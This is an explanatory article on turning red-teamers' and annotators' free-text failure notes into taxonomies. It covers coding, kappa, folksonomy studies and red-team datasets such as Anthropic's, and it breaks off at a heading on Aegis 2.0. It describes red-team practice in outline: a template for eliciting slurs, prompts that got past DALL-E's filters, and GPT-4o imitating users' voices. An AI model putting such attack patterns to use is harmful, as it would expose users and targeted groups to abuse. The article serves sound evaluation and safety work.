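# Building failure-mode taxonomies from free-text labels by red-teamers and annotators

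## What free-text labels are and how they become categories

A free-text label is a word, phrase or short note that someone testing an AI system writes to describe a failure, instead of choosing from a list. Such labels often come from red-teamers, who attack a system on purpose to find its flaws before someone hostile does, and from annotators, who read a system's output and judge it. A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system departs from what people wanted of it. A taxonomy of failure modes is a fixed set of defined categories, often in levels, to which a team assigns the failures it finds. Turning free-text labels into a taxonomy is difficult, mostly because of how the labels are worded.

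Take an invented case. A travel company runs an assistant that can look up hotel bookings, read the company's policies and cancel reservations. A customer asks whether she would get her money back if she cancelled a room. The assistant calls the policy lookup, which times out, and it does not try again. It tells her that she can cancel for a full refund until the day before arrival. She agrees, and it cancels. The room was non-refundable, so she loses €340. Five people read the transcript (the full record of a conversation or agent run, here including the assistant's calls to its tools), and each leaves one note:

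1. "Hallucination."
2. "Made up the refund policy."
3. "Invented cancellation terms after lookup timed out, no retry."
4. "Customer out €340."
5. "Another Lisbon."

All five are accurate. A program that sorted them by wording would report five different failures, each with one occurrence.

Notes 2 and 3 describe the same behaviour in different words, a problem called synonymy. In *The Structure of Collaborative Tagging Systems*, a study of how people label web bookmarks, Golder and Huberman give the example of "television" and "tv", and point out that a searcher cannot know how many relevant items a query missed. Likewise, anyone who counts only the notes that say "made up the refund policy" gets a number that is too low and cannot tell by how much.

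"Hallucination" has the opposite problem. Suppose its writer used the same word last week for an assistant that falsely claimed to have sent an email, and a colleague uses it for any wrong date. One label then covers several failures, which is called polysemy, and its count combines problems that need different repairs. The word is also much broader than note 3. Golder and Huberman attribute such differences in granularity partly to expertise. In the experiments they cite, a dog expert says "beagle" where a bird expert says "dog". Similarly, an engineer who maintains the lookup tool will tend to write about timeouts.

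"Another Lisbon" is an idiosyncratic label, meaning that only its author understands it. It refers to an earlier transcript about a hotel in Lisbon. It may be the most useful of the five notes because its author has noticed that the failure recurs, so someone should ask the author about it before deleting it. When many people label items freely, without a controlled vocabulary, their labels form a folksonomy, a term that comes from bookmarking sites.

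The notes also describe different parts of the event. The timeout and the missing retry are part of the cause, the invented terms are the behaviour, and the €340 is the harm. Cause, behaviour and harm are facets, or independent dimensions of description. If a single list mixes facets, a reader has to choose between answers that are all true.

### Why testers write freely, and why that is not enough

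A form with a fixed list of failures would avoid most of this mess, but it would have no box for a failure that its writers did not foresee. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe giving outside testers open-ended instructions when the aim is to discover new risks. They report that in tests of GPT-4o's speech mode, the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Few people would likely have put that on a checklist beforehand. A team can also combine free text with structured fields, as OpenAI usually does by having testers record details such as the domain of the finding and a risk level, with notes on how they arrived at the level.

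Fixed lists can also hide failures by lumping them together. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had language models draw categories from agent transcripts and compared these with human experts' lists for the same tasks. On a simulated shopping site, the experts' category "inefficient plan" grouped agents that alternated between paging through results and starting over with other kinds of waste that need different fixes. On a set of household tasks, the experts had categories for invalid and impossible actions but none for failing to act when the task required it. The experts had also built their lists from transcripts, so reading the data first only partly prevents these problems.

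But with only free-text notes, nobody can tell how often a failure happens when it is recorded under nine names, or compare March's notes with June's if different people wrote them. A note like "Customer out €340" also doesn't show whether the people who maintain the lookup tool or the people who train the model should act on it.

### From notes to counts

The first step is to choose a sample of transcripts to read. The sample determines what the failure counts measure. If it consists of customer complaints, the counts show what share of complaints involve each failure. Red-team transcripts come from people trying to make the system fail, so failure rates in them don't estimate how often ordinary customers encounter those failures.

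The next step is open coding, in which readers write descriptive labels on the raw material before any categories exist. The five notes are a rough version of this. A careful coder would split note 3 into "states terms no source supports" and "no retry after timeout", and attach the passage that each describes. Different coders will use different vocabularies. In *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis*, Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024) mention the codes "User Feedback" and "Feedback from User", two labels for one idea. They argue that agreement scores do not suit this stage, because it has no single correct answer and aims to capture as much as possible. They instead merge everyone's codes and measure what each coder contributed to the whole.

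One merging procedure first combines codes whose labels have similar wording. A language model then writes a definition for each code from its label and examples, and the procedure merges the codes again using both labels and definitions. In a small test on 127 chat messages, every stage reduced the number of codes, but the measures of each coder's contribution changed significantly only after definitions were added. This is some evidence that wording alone is a poor guide to whether two labels mean the same thing.

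Axial coding then groups the labels into named, related categories. For the travel assistant, "made up the refund policy" and "invented cancellation terms" go into one behaviour category, "no retry after timeout" goes under causes, and the lost money goes under harms. One transcript can then have an entry under each of these three facets.

The team writes the result down as a codebook: a list of categories with definitions, boundary rules and examples. An entry might read:

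> *Unsupported terms* applies when the assistant states a rule, price or deadline that doesn't appear in any document or tool result in the transcript. For example, the assistant promises a full refund after the policy lookup fails. If a document contains the rule but the assistant misreads it, *Misread source* applies instead.

The boundary rule matters most here because it settles cases on which two reasonable people would otherwise disagree. Codebooks normally also include a residual "Other" category for whatever fits no definition, and if it keeps growing, the codebook is missing a category.

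Once the codebook is written, the team relabels the whole sample, including the transcripts it read first. Teams are tempted to skip this step, but then labels introduced late can be missing from earlier transcripts where they apply. One user in Golder and Huberman's data began using a certain tag only at about the 2,500th bookmark. If the tag marked a distinction the user had just learned to draw, a search for it would miss any earlier bookmarks that it fit. Similarly, if a tester starts writing "no retry" in week three, that failure will seem to begin in week three even if it occurred earlier. The relabelling can be done by people or by an LLM judge, which is a language model that assigns categories or scores to transcripts.

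Counting comes last: the number of transcripts that carry a category, divided by the number that someone checked for it.

### Grounded theory and saturation

Open and axial coding come from grounded theory, a method that the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss developed while studying dying patients in hospitals and described in a 1967 book. The researcher builds categories from the material rather than starting from a hypothesis, comparing each new incident with earlier ones and revising the categories to fit. The term "axial coding" came later, in Strauss's work with Juliet Corbin. They proposed relating codes to one another as conditions, actions and consequences, which are close to the cause, behaviour and harm that the five notes mixed together.

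Grounded theorists go on to theoretical coding, which Lu and colleagues describe as integrating the categories into a coherent account of the phenomenon. A team that wants only a taxonomy can stop before this stage. Relabelling and counting belong to a different tradition, deductive coding, in which people apply an existing scheme. It helps to keep the two halves apart. Demanding agreement during open coding will lose notes like "Another Lisbon", but a team needs to check agreement during relabelling to know whether anyone else could reproduce its counts.

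The usual advice is to keep reading until saturation, the point at which new material stops producing new categories, before closing the codebook. Glaser and Strauss's 1967 definition was more demanding, according to *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017). It applied to one category at a time. A category was saturated when the researcher learned nothing more about its properties from further data, and the researcher was supposed to look for the most varied cases before concluding this. Later writers introduced the "no new codes" version. It is easier to check and is the sense that matters for most failure taxonomies, but a team can satisfy it and still understand its categories badly.

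Saunders and colleagues raise two problems with saturation that also apply to failure-mode taxonomies. First, saturation is a prediction about unread material based on material someone has read, so a team that samples only refund conversations may reach saturation without seeing a single rebooking failure. Statistical estimates of how many categories remain unseen can help, but only within the population the team sampled. Second, saturation follows automatically from how people code. Three very broad categories will saturate within a dozen transcripts, whether or not they are good categories.

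### Cohen's kappa

To check the relabelling, two people apply the codebook to the same transcripts without consulting each other. The simplest measure is the share of transcripts on which they agree. Some of that agreement would arise even if neither had looked at the transcripts, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

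A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and negative values are worse than chance. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 transcripts contains *Unsupported terms*:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 of 100 transcripts, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each rater says yes 30% of the time. If they answered at those rates regardless of content, both would say yes on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 of the transcripts and both would say no on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which means the raters achieved roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

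The same level of raw agreement can yield very different kappas, depending on how common the category is. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare two tables of 100 items in which the raters agree on 85. Kappa is 0.70 in the table where yes and no are about equally frequent, but 0.32 in the table where both raters say yes to most items. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, report an extreme case from practice. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. Observed agreement was 0.84, but kappa was only 0.04 because nearly every trial randomised individuals.

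Both papers treat this as a defect of kappa and recommend different statistics to replace it. For failure taxonomies the defect is partly useful, because most failure modes are rare and the rare class is the one a safety team cares about. In the clinical-trial example, one evaluator never used "community" while the other two used it four and six times, so there was no trial that all three put in that rare class. Zec and colleagues prefer a statistic called AC1, which is 0.88 on the same ratings and doesn't reveal this disagreement. If two raters each flag 4 transcripts in 100 and share only 2 of them, they agree on 96% of the sample but disagree on 4 of the 6 transcripts that either flagged, and kappa is about 0.48. Publishing the full table beside the statistic lets readers see which situation produced the number.

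Kappa in this form also assumes that each item belongs to exactly one category. Since a transcript can show several failures, teams often compute kappa separately for each category, based on whether annotators agree that the category applies. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) generalises kappa to items with more than one category, but still recommends checking the value for each category because the overall value can obscure the paradox.

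Agreement statistics don't show whether a category is useful. Two raters could reach a kappa of 1 on "the assistant mentions money" and learn nothing useful about the assistant. Shankar and Bangdiwala use the standard terms, reliability for agreement between raters and validity for agreement with a known correct answer. Free-text failure notes rarely come with a known correct answer, so a team has to judge its categories by how it plans to use them.

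### The decisions a taxonomy serves

One such decision, whether to release a system, depends heavily on the harm facet, since one rare and severe failure can outweigh a hundred irritating ones. When testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found a class of prompts that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, OpenAI strengthened the defences before deployment, according to Ahmad and colleagues. Choosing what to fix first depends on frequency and harm together, and also on cause, which determines who does the fixing. For the travel assistant, an engineer could act on the label "no retry after timeout" in an afternoon, but the label "hallucination" doesn't show who should fix the failure or how.

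An automated test needs a behaviour that a program or an LLM judge can recognise in a transcript. GPT-4o's imitation of voices met this condition, and OpenAI built evaluations that detect when the model's speech departs from its preset reference voice.

The codebook has to meet the strictest requirements for the remaining decision, whether a new version is better than the old one. If the rate of *Unsupported terms* drops from 8% to 3% between versions, the team has to know that it drew both samples the same way and that nobody narrowed the category's definition between them.

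## Social bookmarking sites: when free tags converge and when they do not

The travel assistant's five notes are invented, but experiments from the 1980s suggest that such variety is normal. People with little training on a computer system type whatever word comes to mind, and the system has to recognise it. To address this problem, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied which words people spontaneously choose for objects in five domains related to computer applications. In every domain, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. In a 1983 study by the same researchers, which included recipes for main courses, random pairs of people chose the same word 10 to 20 percent of the time, according to an excerpt on Durusau's blog *Another Word For It*.

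The chance of a match follows from how popular each name is. Suppose people choose name $i$ for an object with probability $p_i$, independently of one another. Two people both choose it with probability $p_i \times p_i$, so the chance that they match on any name is

$$\text{match chance} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

Suppose an object has five names, which people choose with probabilities 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The chance that two people choose the same name is 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.225. Chance agreement in Cohen's kappa is the same sum when both raters use each category at the same rate, but here both people are looking at the object they name.

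The formula also implies a limit on how many people a single name can serve. The square of the most popular name's probability can't exceed the whole sum, so if the match chance is below 0.20, fewer than 45% of people use even the best name. A designer who picks a personal favourite does worse. Furnas and colleagues estimated from simulations that a system built on one designer's word would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time in many common situations. They proposed unlimited aliasing, in which the system accepts every word people use for an object. In the example, the top name alone serves 30% of people, the top three serve 75%, and all five serve everyone. In a passage Durusau quotes, the 1987 paper puts the improvement from rich alias lists at three to five times.

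A codebook can use aliases too, by recording that "made up the refund policy" and "invented cancellation terms" both lead to *Unsupported terms*. This works only if the two writers meant the same thing. Voß (2007), in *Tagging, Folksonomy & Co*, draws on library science to split indexing into conceptual analysis, which is deciding what an item is about and which aspects matter, and translation, which is finding words for it. The refund notes differ only in translation. "Customer out €340" comes from a different analysis of the event, and "hallucination" fits several categories, so neither can serve as an alias. Voß also notes that many studies have found high consistency among indexers very hard to achieve.

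### How soon the tags on a page settle

In a naming experiment, each person's word counts once and participants don't have to use the chosen names afterward. On del.icio.us (later Delicious), a site where people saved and tagged web bookmarks, thousands of people could label the same page and see each other's labels. Researchers could therefore observe whether a shared vocabulary formed.

Golder and Huberman collected the complete histories of 212 pages that appeared on the site's "popular" list over four days in June 2005, a total of 19,422 bookmarks. Although people's tags varied widely, each tag's share of all the tags on a page usually became nearly fixed after the first 100 or so bookmarks. This could happen before a page became popular, and one page reached its stable mix at least 100 days before its burst of popularity. The average page in the sample had only about 92 bookmarks, though,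 so the finding comes from the pages with longer histories, and the published charts of tag shares cover two of them.

Halpin, Robu and Shepherd (2007), in *The Complex Dynamics of Collaborative Tagging*, objected that this work offered no method for determining whether a page had stabilised. They call a page's tags stable when new users mostly repeat the existing tags in the same proportions. People can keep adding tags, including new ones, without disturbing stability in this sense. To measure it, researchers can compare the page's tag shares at two times with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

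$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the shares of tag $x$ at the two times. The result is zero if the shares have not changed. For two tags that start evenly split, a shift to 60/40 gives about 0.03 and a shift to 90/10 gives about 0.74.

Bollen and Halpin (2009), in *The Role of Tag Suggestions in Folksonomies*, summarise research finding that the tags on a page stabilise after it has been tagged about 100 to 150 times. Tag frequencies roughly follow a power law, with a few tags used very often and a long tail of idiosyncratic ones used rarely.

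Some of this stability would appear even if taggers didn't influence each other. Suppose they work independently and 30% of them favour a certain word. The standard error of the word's observed share is 23 percentage points after 4 labels and less than 5 after 100. Shares settle as labels accumulate for the same reason that opinion polls get more precise with more respondents. So stable shares don't show that taggers negotiated a shared vocabulary or copied each other.

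### Models in which users copy

Copying can produce flat lines too. Golder and Huberman illustrate this with an urn that contains one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats the process. The fraction of red balls eventually settles, but chance determines the value. After two draws, for example, the urn is equally likely to contain one, two or three red balls out of four. If the experiment starts again with one ball of each colour, the fraction will settle at a different value.

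Independent taggers with fixed preferences, by contrast, would arrive at about the same shares every time. Each page on del.icio.us had only one history, and one would have to run it twice to tell the two processes apart by their final shares. Golder and Huberman thought both imitation and shared knowledge contributed. The site made copying easy by showing users the most common tags for a page, but the proportions also settled for less common tags that it didn't show.

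Another limitation of the urn is that nobody can add a new colour. Halpin and colleagues describe a process that allows new tags. For example, a page receives the tag "piano", then "music", then "piano" again because a user repeats an existing tag, and then "digital". The share of "piano" goes from 1 to 1/2 to 2/3 and back to 1/2. When a user repeats a tag, the chance of picking a particular one is proportional to how often people have already used it, so popular tags tend to stay popular.

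Cattuto, Loreto and Pietronero, in *Collaborative Tagging and Semiotic Dynamics*, add memory to this process. They treat tagging as writing one long stream of tags:

1. The stream begins with $n_0$ tags.
2. At each step, with probability $p$, the user invents a tag that has never occurred in the stream.
3. Otherwise the user copies an earlier tag. The chance of copying the one that lies $x$ steps back is $Q(x) = a/(x+\tau)$, where $a$ makes the chances add up to 1.
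4. The tag goes at the end of the stream, and the process repeats.

The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly users prefer recent tags. If $\tau$ is 100, a user is about half as likely to copy a tag from 100 steps back as the latest one, and about one-eleventh as likely to copy one from 1,000 steps back. If $\tau$ is 20, the user is only about one-fiftieth as likely to copy the tag from 1,000 steps back as the latest one.

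To test the model, Cattuto and colleagues chose a tag and collected the tags that people used with it. For "blog" they had 37,974 posts containing 124,171 tags, of which 10,617 were distinct. They did the same for "ajax" and "xml" on del.icio.us and for "H5N1" on Connotea, a site for academic references. They then ranked the tags in each set by frequency and adjusted $p$, $\tau$ and $n_0$ until the simulated curve matched the real one. In the best fit for "blog", users invented a tag 6% of the time and $\tau$ was 100. For "ajax", which has a narrower meaning, the values were 3% and 20.

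The model fit all four sets very well. It reproduces both the long tail of rare tags, which falls off more steeply than simple copying without memory would predict, and the flatter top of the curve, where several tags have similar frequencies. Cattuto and colleagues suggest that part of this flattening comes from competition between equivalent tags, such as "blog" and "blogs", though they put more weight on the mixture of general and specific terms.

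They also measured how often two tags a given distance apart in the "blog" stream were identical. At long distances, the frequency levelled off at the sum of the squared tag probabilities, which is also the formula for the match chance in the naming experiments. This level rose across three successive windows of 30,000 tags, so the vocabulary around "blog" was becoming more concentrated even as people kept inventing tags.

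None of this proves that users copy tags. Bollen and Halpin point out that many different processes can generate a power law, including very unrealistic ones, so fitting the curve doesn't show what caused it. They add that nobody had tested the model on the tags of single pages, which is where a consensus about how to describe something would have to form. The model also assumes that people invent tags at a constant rate, but in real systems vocabulary growth slows.

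I would add, if a model could be judged by what it leaves out, that tags in it have no meaning. -

The process would run the same way if every tag were a nonsense word, so it can't explain why someone invents a tag or why others adopt it. Halpin and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own model. The oldest tags on a page aren't always the most popular, because a newcomer sometimes describes an aspect that earlier users missed. In a similar case reported by Golder and Huberman, "Ajax" came to stand for a set of web technologies that previously had no name, and its use then surged on at least one page.

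### Convergence without suggestions

Bollen and Halpin tested whether a shared distribution of tags can form without copying. They randomly assigned 300 people to tag 11 websites either with or without suggestions, which were the seven most popular del.icio.us tags for each site. After excluding 78 people who tagged nothing, they had 222 participants and 7,250 tags, or about three tags per person per site.

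Participants who saw tag suggestions and those who saw none produced roughly the same curve, with a few common tags and a long tail. The exponents that describe its steepness were 2.07 with suggestions and 2.18 without, not a significant difference. A power law fitted the tags better when participants saw no suggestions. Those participants had no tags to copy, so copying can't be necessary for the curve.

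Suggestions did affect which words people chose. The group's own top seven tags included about 52% of the seven most popular del.icio.us tags without suggestions and about 81% with them, a difference of two tags on a typical site. Suggested tags made up 57% of the tags used by participants who saw the list and 35% of those used by participants who did not. Bollen and Halpin calculate from such figures that people imitated a suggestion about one time in three, after allowing for the tags they would have chosen anyway.

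Bollen and Halpin conclude that background knowledge influences tagging much more than imitation does. That seems right for the shape of the curve, but less clear for the words that make it up. Two groups can produce identical curves with entirely different words, and anyone who counts failures by label needs the words to match. The experiment also used fixed suggestions instead of drawing them from earlier participants' tags, so it couldn't show how far a tag's early lead grows when a site keeps suggesting popular tags to its users. The websites were about lifestyle topics, and Bollen and Halpin note that suggestions may have more influence on specialised subjects.

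Suggestions also shortened the long tail. This may be welcome on a bookmarking site, but it is a concern for a team looking for unknown failures, because a new failure first appears as a label that nobody else has used. Asking labellers whether the suggestions affected them may not help. In an earlier experiment that Bollen and Halpin discuss, about a third of people's tags came from the suggested list, yet most participants said they generally ignored it. Perhaps they would have chosen many of those words anyway, or perhaps they didn't notice they were copying.

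### A few people do much of the tagging

Lorince, Zorowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Wisdom of the Few?*, show how far real taggers depart from the average user that the models so far have assumed. They analysed Delicious, the photo site Flickr and the music site Last.fm, each with between 50 million and 140 million annotations (an annotation is one person's use of one tag on one item). On each site they defined "supertaggers" as the most active taggers who together made half of all annotations. They say this cut-off is arbitrary, since there is no natural break in activity between taggers.

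| | Last.fm | Flickr | Delicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supertaggers, as a share of all taggers | 0.97% | 2.55% | 4.25% |
| Distinct tags that only supertaggers used | 22% | 32% | 32% |
| Distinct tags that only other taggers used | 61% | 50% | 51% |
| Distinct tags that both groups used | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Annotations that used one of these common tags | 93% | 88% | 95% |

About 4% of taggers on Delicious, the "supertaggers", were the only source of nearly a third of the distinct tags. The median supertagger used 427 different tags, compared with 19 for everyone else. But most tags used by only one group were rare, and many occurred only once, so the size of a vocabulary is a poor guide to how much of it people share.

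Heavy users and everyone else largely agreed on which of the most popular tags were more common. Lorince and colleagues estimate that this common core contains 57 tags on Delicious, 333 on Flickr and 224 on Last.fm, accounting for 28%, 31% and 54% of annotations respectively. Heavy users apparently didn't impose their own vocabulary on everyone else, at least among popular tags. But in a small project, one prolific labeller's pet term can easily become the most common label. In red-team projects, too, a few workers can produce a large share of the attacks.

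The sites also differed in whether people labelled the same things. On Delicious and Last.fm, supertaggers and other users agreed more often on an item's most popular tag as the item accumulated annotations. Agreement was lower on Last.fm, even though its users could browse all the tags on an item and Delicious users saw only the top few, so seeing other people's labels evidently doesn't guarantee consensus. On Flickr, people tagged only their own photos, so no photo in the data had tags from several people who could converge on a description. Flickr users still shared general words such as "family", "travel" and "wedding".

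### What this implies for red-team labels

Free tags on an item seem to converge when many people label it and either see one another's labels or share enough background to choose similar words. These studies examined bookmarks, music and photos, so applying their findings to AI failures is an inference.

Red-team labelling often involves too few people for names to converge. Tag shares on del.icio.us took about 100 bookmarks to settle, while a transcript may have only one to four labellers, working independently. If four people label a failure whose five possible names have the probabilities used earlier, they will produce 2.9 different names on average. All four will choose the same name only 1.4% of the time, and each will choose a different name about 16% of the time. If red-teamers describe only the conversations they produced themselves, the arrangement resembles Flickr, and there is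 no second description to compare.

Pooling labels from many transcripts would provide enough of them, but the team would need to know which transcripts show the same failure. On del.icio.us, the web address showed that a thousand people were tagging the same page. Failures have no such identifier, and the purpose of the taxonomy is to decide which transcripts belong together, so a team can't wait for labels to converge before making that decision.

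Testers may also lack a shared background. A company that recruits chemists, lawyers and security researchers to find different problems should expect them to describe those problems differently. It could show testers each other's labels, but it would risk losing some of the unusual descriptions it hired them to provide.

Even if the proportions did stabilise, the synonyms would remain. Suppose 30% of labels for a failure say "made up policy" and 25% say "invented terms". If those shares stayed constant over 10,000 labels, a count of either phrase would still miss most cases of the failure. Copying doesn't necessarily help, because users copy both phrases. In the urn, a colour that makes up 30% of the balls will on average still make up 30% after any number of further draws. Someone has to decide that the two phrases mean the same thing and merge them.

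Copying also weakens agreement as evidence that a label is right. If an annotation tool suggests earlier reviewers' labels and the first reviewer of the refund transcript writes "hallucination", later reviewers may accept the suggestion because it is roughly true and saves them typing. Fifty identical labels might then reflect only one person's judgement. In the urn, drawing red first raises the expected final share of red from one half to two thirds, even though red was no better a choice than black.

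Agreement between reviewers is more informative when they write their labels before seeing anyone else's, because they can't have copied each other's labels, but they can still share a mistake. If they all learned to call any false statement a hallucination, they will each give the refund transcript that label, and none will record that the policy lookup timed out.

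## Safety datasets from 2022 to 2025: red-teamers' descriptions, reviewers' tags and the "Other" box

Between November 2021 and June 2022, the AI company Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers to attack its language models and collected 38,961 conversations. The researchers asked workers to write a short description of each attack before starting it (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). That produced almost 39,000 free-text labels, far more than the hundred or so bookmarks after which tags on a del.icio.us page settled. But these labels are spread over thousands of different conversations, and the researchers didn't build their categories from them.

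Workers chose their own topics. They saw a brief list of examples and then tried to make the assistant say harmful things, keeping to one topic per conversation. At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one, without being given a definition of "harmful". At the end the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

The researchers found one use for the descriptions, which was to estimate how harmful each attacker's intention was. They scored the descriptions with a model Anthropic had trained to rate how harmless an assistant's reply is. The scores let them check that some models hadn't simply received more harmful attacks than others. They caution that the scoring model was trained on assistants' replies, not on descriptions of attackers' intentions.

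Workers wrote the descriptions before anything had gone wrong, which makes them less useful for identifying failure modes. Workers rated only about 35% of their attacks as successful, so most descriptions name a failure that didn't happen. Even when an attack works, the description can point to the wrong failure. In one published conversation, a worker tried to extract personal information and the assistant produced an address. The researchers checked and found that no such place exists, so the assistant had made something up rather than leaked private information as the worker had planned.

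### A map with hand-drawn borders

Ganguli and colleagues looked for categories in the transcripts instead. They took embeddings from inside Anthropic's largest model and averaged them over each transcript. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and similar texts usually get similar numbers. A program called UMAP then reduced each averaged list to two numbers while trying to keep neighbours close together, so that every attack became a point on a map. The researchers drew ellipses around groups of points and named each group.

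Some clusters were predictable, such as attempts to get discriminatory or offensive replies. Others surprised the researchers, including a small one of subtle attempts to elicit misinformation and another about animal abuse. One cluster contained 916 attempts to get personal data, so the team wrote a text filter for addresses, phone numbers and identity numbers, and removed what it caught before releasing the dataset. A rough category was good enough for that decision, which didn't depend on whether the true number was 916 or 1,100.

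Comparing counts requires better-defined borders, and Ganguli and colleagues don't report whether a second person would have drawn the same ellipses. A later map gives some idea of how much the borders matter. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a red-teaming study from Google DeepMind, mapped samples of up to 4,000 dialogues from each of four sources: Anthropic's dataset, a red-teaming exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON, the study's own attacks, and conversations that users of a real system had flagged as undesirable.

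This time an algorithm drew the borders, by repeatedly joining neighbouring clusters until twenty remained. Two reviewers named each cluster independently. The table gives eight of the twenty, with each cluster's share of the dialogues from each source:

| Cluster name | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help requests for malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
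| Creative writing, sexually explicit | 16% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Crime, malicious use | 15% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| Gender/race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 3% | 13% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Refusal, AI training | 3% | 18% | 1% | 11% |
| Advice, recommendation | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis, software | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |

Synonymy is a problem again, this time among the category names. "Help requests for malicious acts" and "Crime, malicious use" could easily describe the same conversation. They hold 21% and 15% of Anthropic's sample, and if merged would hold 36%, more than twice as much as any other cluster. The algorithm separated them for some numerical reason, but a reader can't tell from the names what it was, and could put a new transcript about a burglary in either.

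The reviewers disagreed on the names of only two clusters. After bringing in a third reviewer and discussing the names, they settled on "Refusal, AI training" and "Punting/unable to respond". Both names describe what the model did, while most of the others describe a subject. The study doesn't explain the disagreement, but it could have arisen because a cluster of refusals may touch on many subjects, so a reviewer looking for a topic would name it differently from one looking for a behaviour.

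The last column also suggests that red-team counts may be a poor estimate of what users complain about. Requests for advice and recommendations make up 30% of the conversations that users flagged, but only about 1% or less of each red-team set. Ranking topics by count would put this cluster near the bottom of Anthropic's data, although it was the largest source of complaints about the other system. Differences between the systems and in writing style may explain part of the gap, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge for their map in general.

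### Twenty tags and a prevalent "Other"

Anthropic also categorized transcripts using a fixed list of 20 topic tags. Ganguli and colleagues compiled the list from two published taxonomies of language-model harms, technology companies' content-moderation guidelines, and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations in the dataset. Three reviewers then read each transcript in a random sample of 1,000. Half the sample came from a model that was only prompted to behave well, and half from a model with further training. Each reviewer could give a transcript up to two tags.

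The five most common tags were "Discrimination & injustice", "Hate speech & offensive language", "Violence & incitement", "Non violent unethical behavior" (lying and cheating, for example) and "Bullying & harassment". Some of these tags overlap. A racist insult aimed at a particular person fits discrimination, hate speech and bullying, but the reviewer can pick only two. Their ranking may therefore partly reflect which tag reviewers usually left out.

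"Other" was also a common tag. Ganguli and colleagues took this as a sign that a fixed set of tags is unlikely to cover everything, and suggested combining a prepared taxonomy with categories built from the data. That seems right, but reviewers may also have used "Other" when they couldn't decide between existing tags. Attacks that no tag covers call for a new category, while indecision calls for a clearer rule for choosing between tags. Finding out which problem applies requires reading the "Other" transcripts, and the paper doesn't describe what they contained.

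The team's list probably misses some categories because they built it by reading the 100 most harmful conversations. That is a good way to find severe harms, but mild or odd failures will seldom appear there. "Other" can include only failures that someone provoked. The researchers saw no attack that involved writing code, although the models had been trained partly on code. In their own informal tests, they also found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the dataset.

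Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement on whether attacks succeeded but give no agreement figure for the tags, so readers can't tell from the paper how closely another set of reviewers would reproduce the tag counts. For success they used Fleiss's kappa, which extends the idea behind Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. Among four raters, the original attacker and the three reviewers, it was 0.32 on the five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) or failure, it rose to 0.49, and among the reviewers alone it reached 0.55. Part of that rise is expected because Fleiss's kappa treats the points on a scale as unrelated categories, so a 3 against a 4 counts as full disagreement, just like a 0 against a 4.

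The researchers call this poor to fair agreement. The disagreement also affects the tags indirectly, since the paper reports the number of attacks and of successful attacks for each tag, and reviewers often disagreed about which attacks succeeded.

### Fifty workers and most of the attacks

About 50 of the workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, much as a few supertaggers did half of the tagging on bookmarking sites. Those 50 averaged roughly 620 attacks each, compared with 28 for each of the others. If one of the 50 had spent all 620 on a single theme, that person alone would have contributed 1.6% of the dataset, while the whole personal-data cluster makes up 2.4%.

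Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which encouraged repetition. Some filled in a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group, starting with a given letter. With 20 groups and 26 letters, the template yields 520 attacks. A tag count would record them all as offensive language, and a reader might conclude that this was the model's main problem when it was only the easiest one to ask about in bulk.

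The loss of information can be calculated for an extreme case. Let $w_i$ be the share of all attacks that worker $i$ made, and suppose that every worker attacked only one theme. The dataset then estimates the share of a theme about as precisely as a smaller number of attacks, each from a different person, would:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 50 workers each made 1.6% of the attacks and the other 274 split the remaining 20% equally, the effective sample size is about 77. A theme with a 10% share would then have a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 0.15 if all 38,961 attacks are treated as independent. The true effective sample size is between 77 and 38,961, because real workers varied their topics and the five conversations in a paid set were typically on five different ones. The tagged sample has the same problem because the researchers drew it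 at random from the attacks, not from the workers.

Ganguli and colleagues controlled for differences between workers when they compared how easily each model failed, and their main results held. That adjustment doesn't correct the topic frequencies, but the public dataset includes an anonymous number for each worker, so anyone can count workers as well as attacks. A category with 500 attacks from 90 people is probably one that many attackers think of. If two people wrote all 500, the category may still matter a great deal, but its size isn't evidence that it does.

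### Aegis 2.0: an "Other" box with a text field

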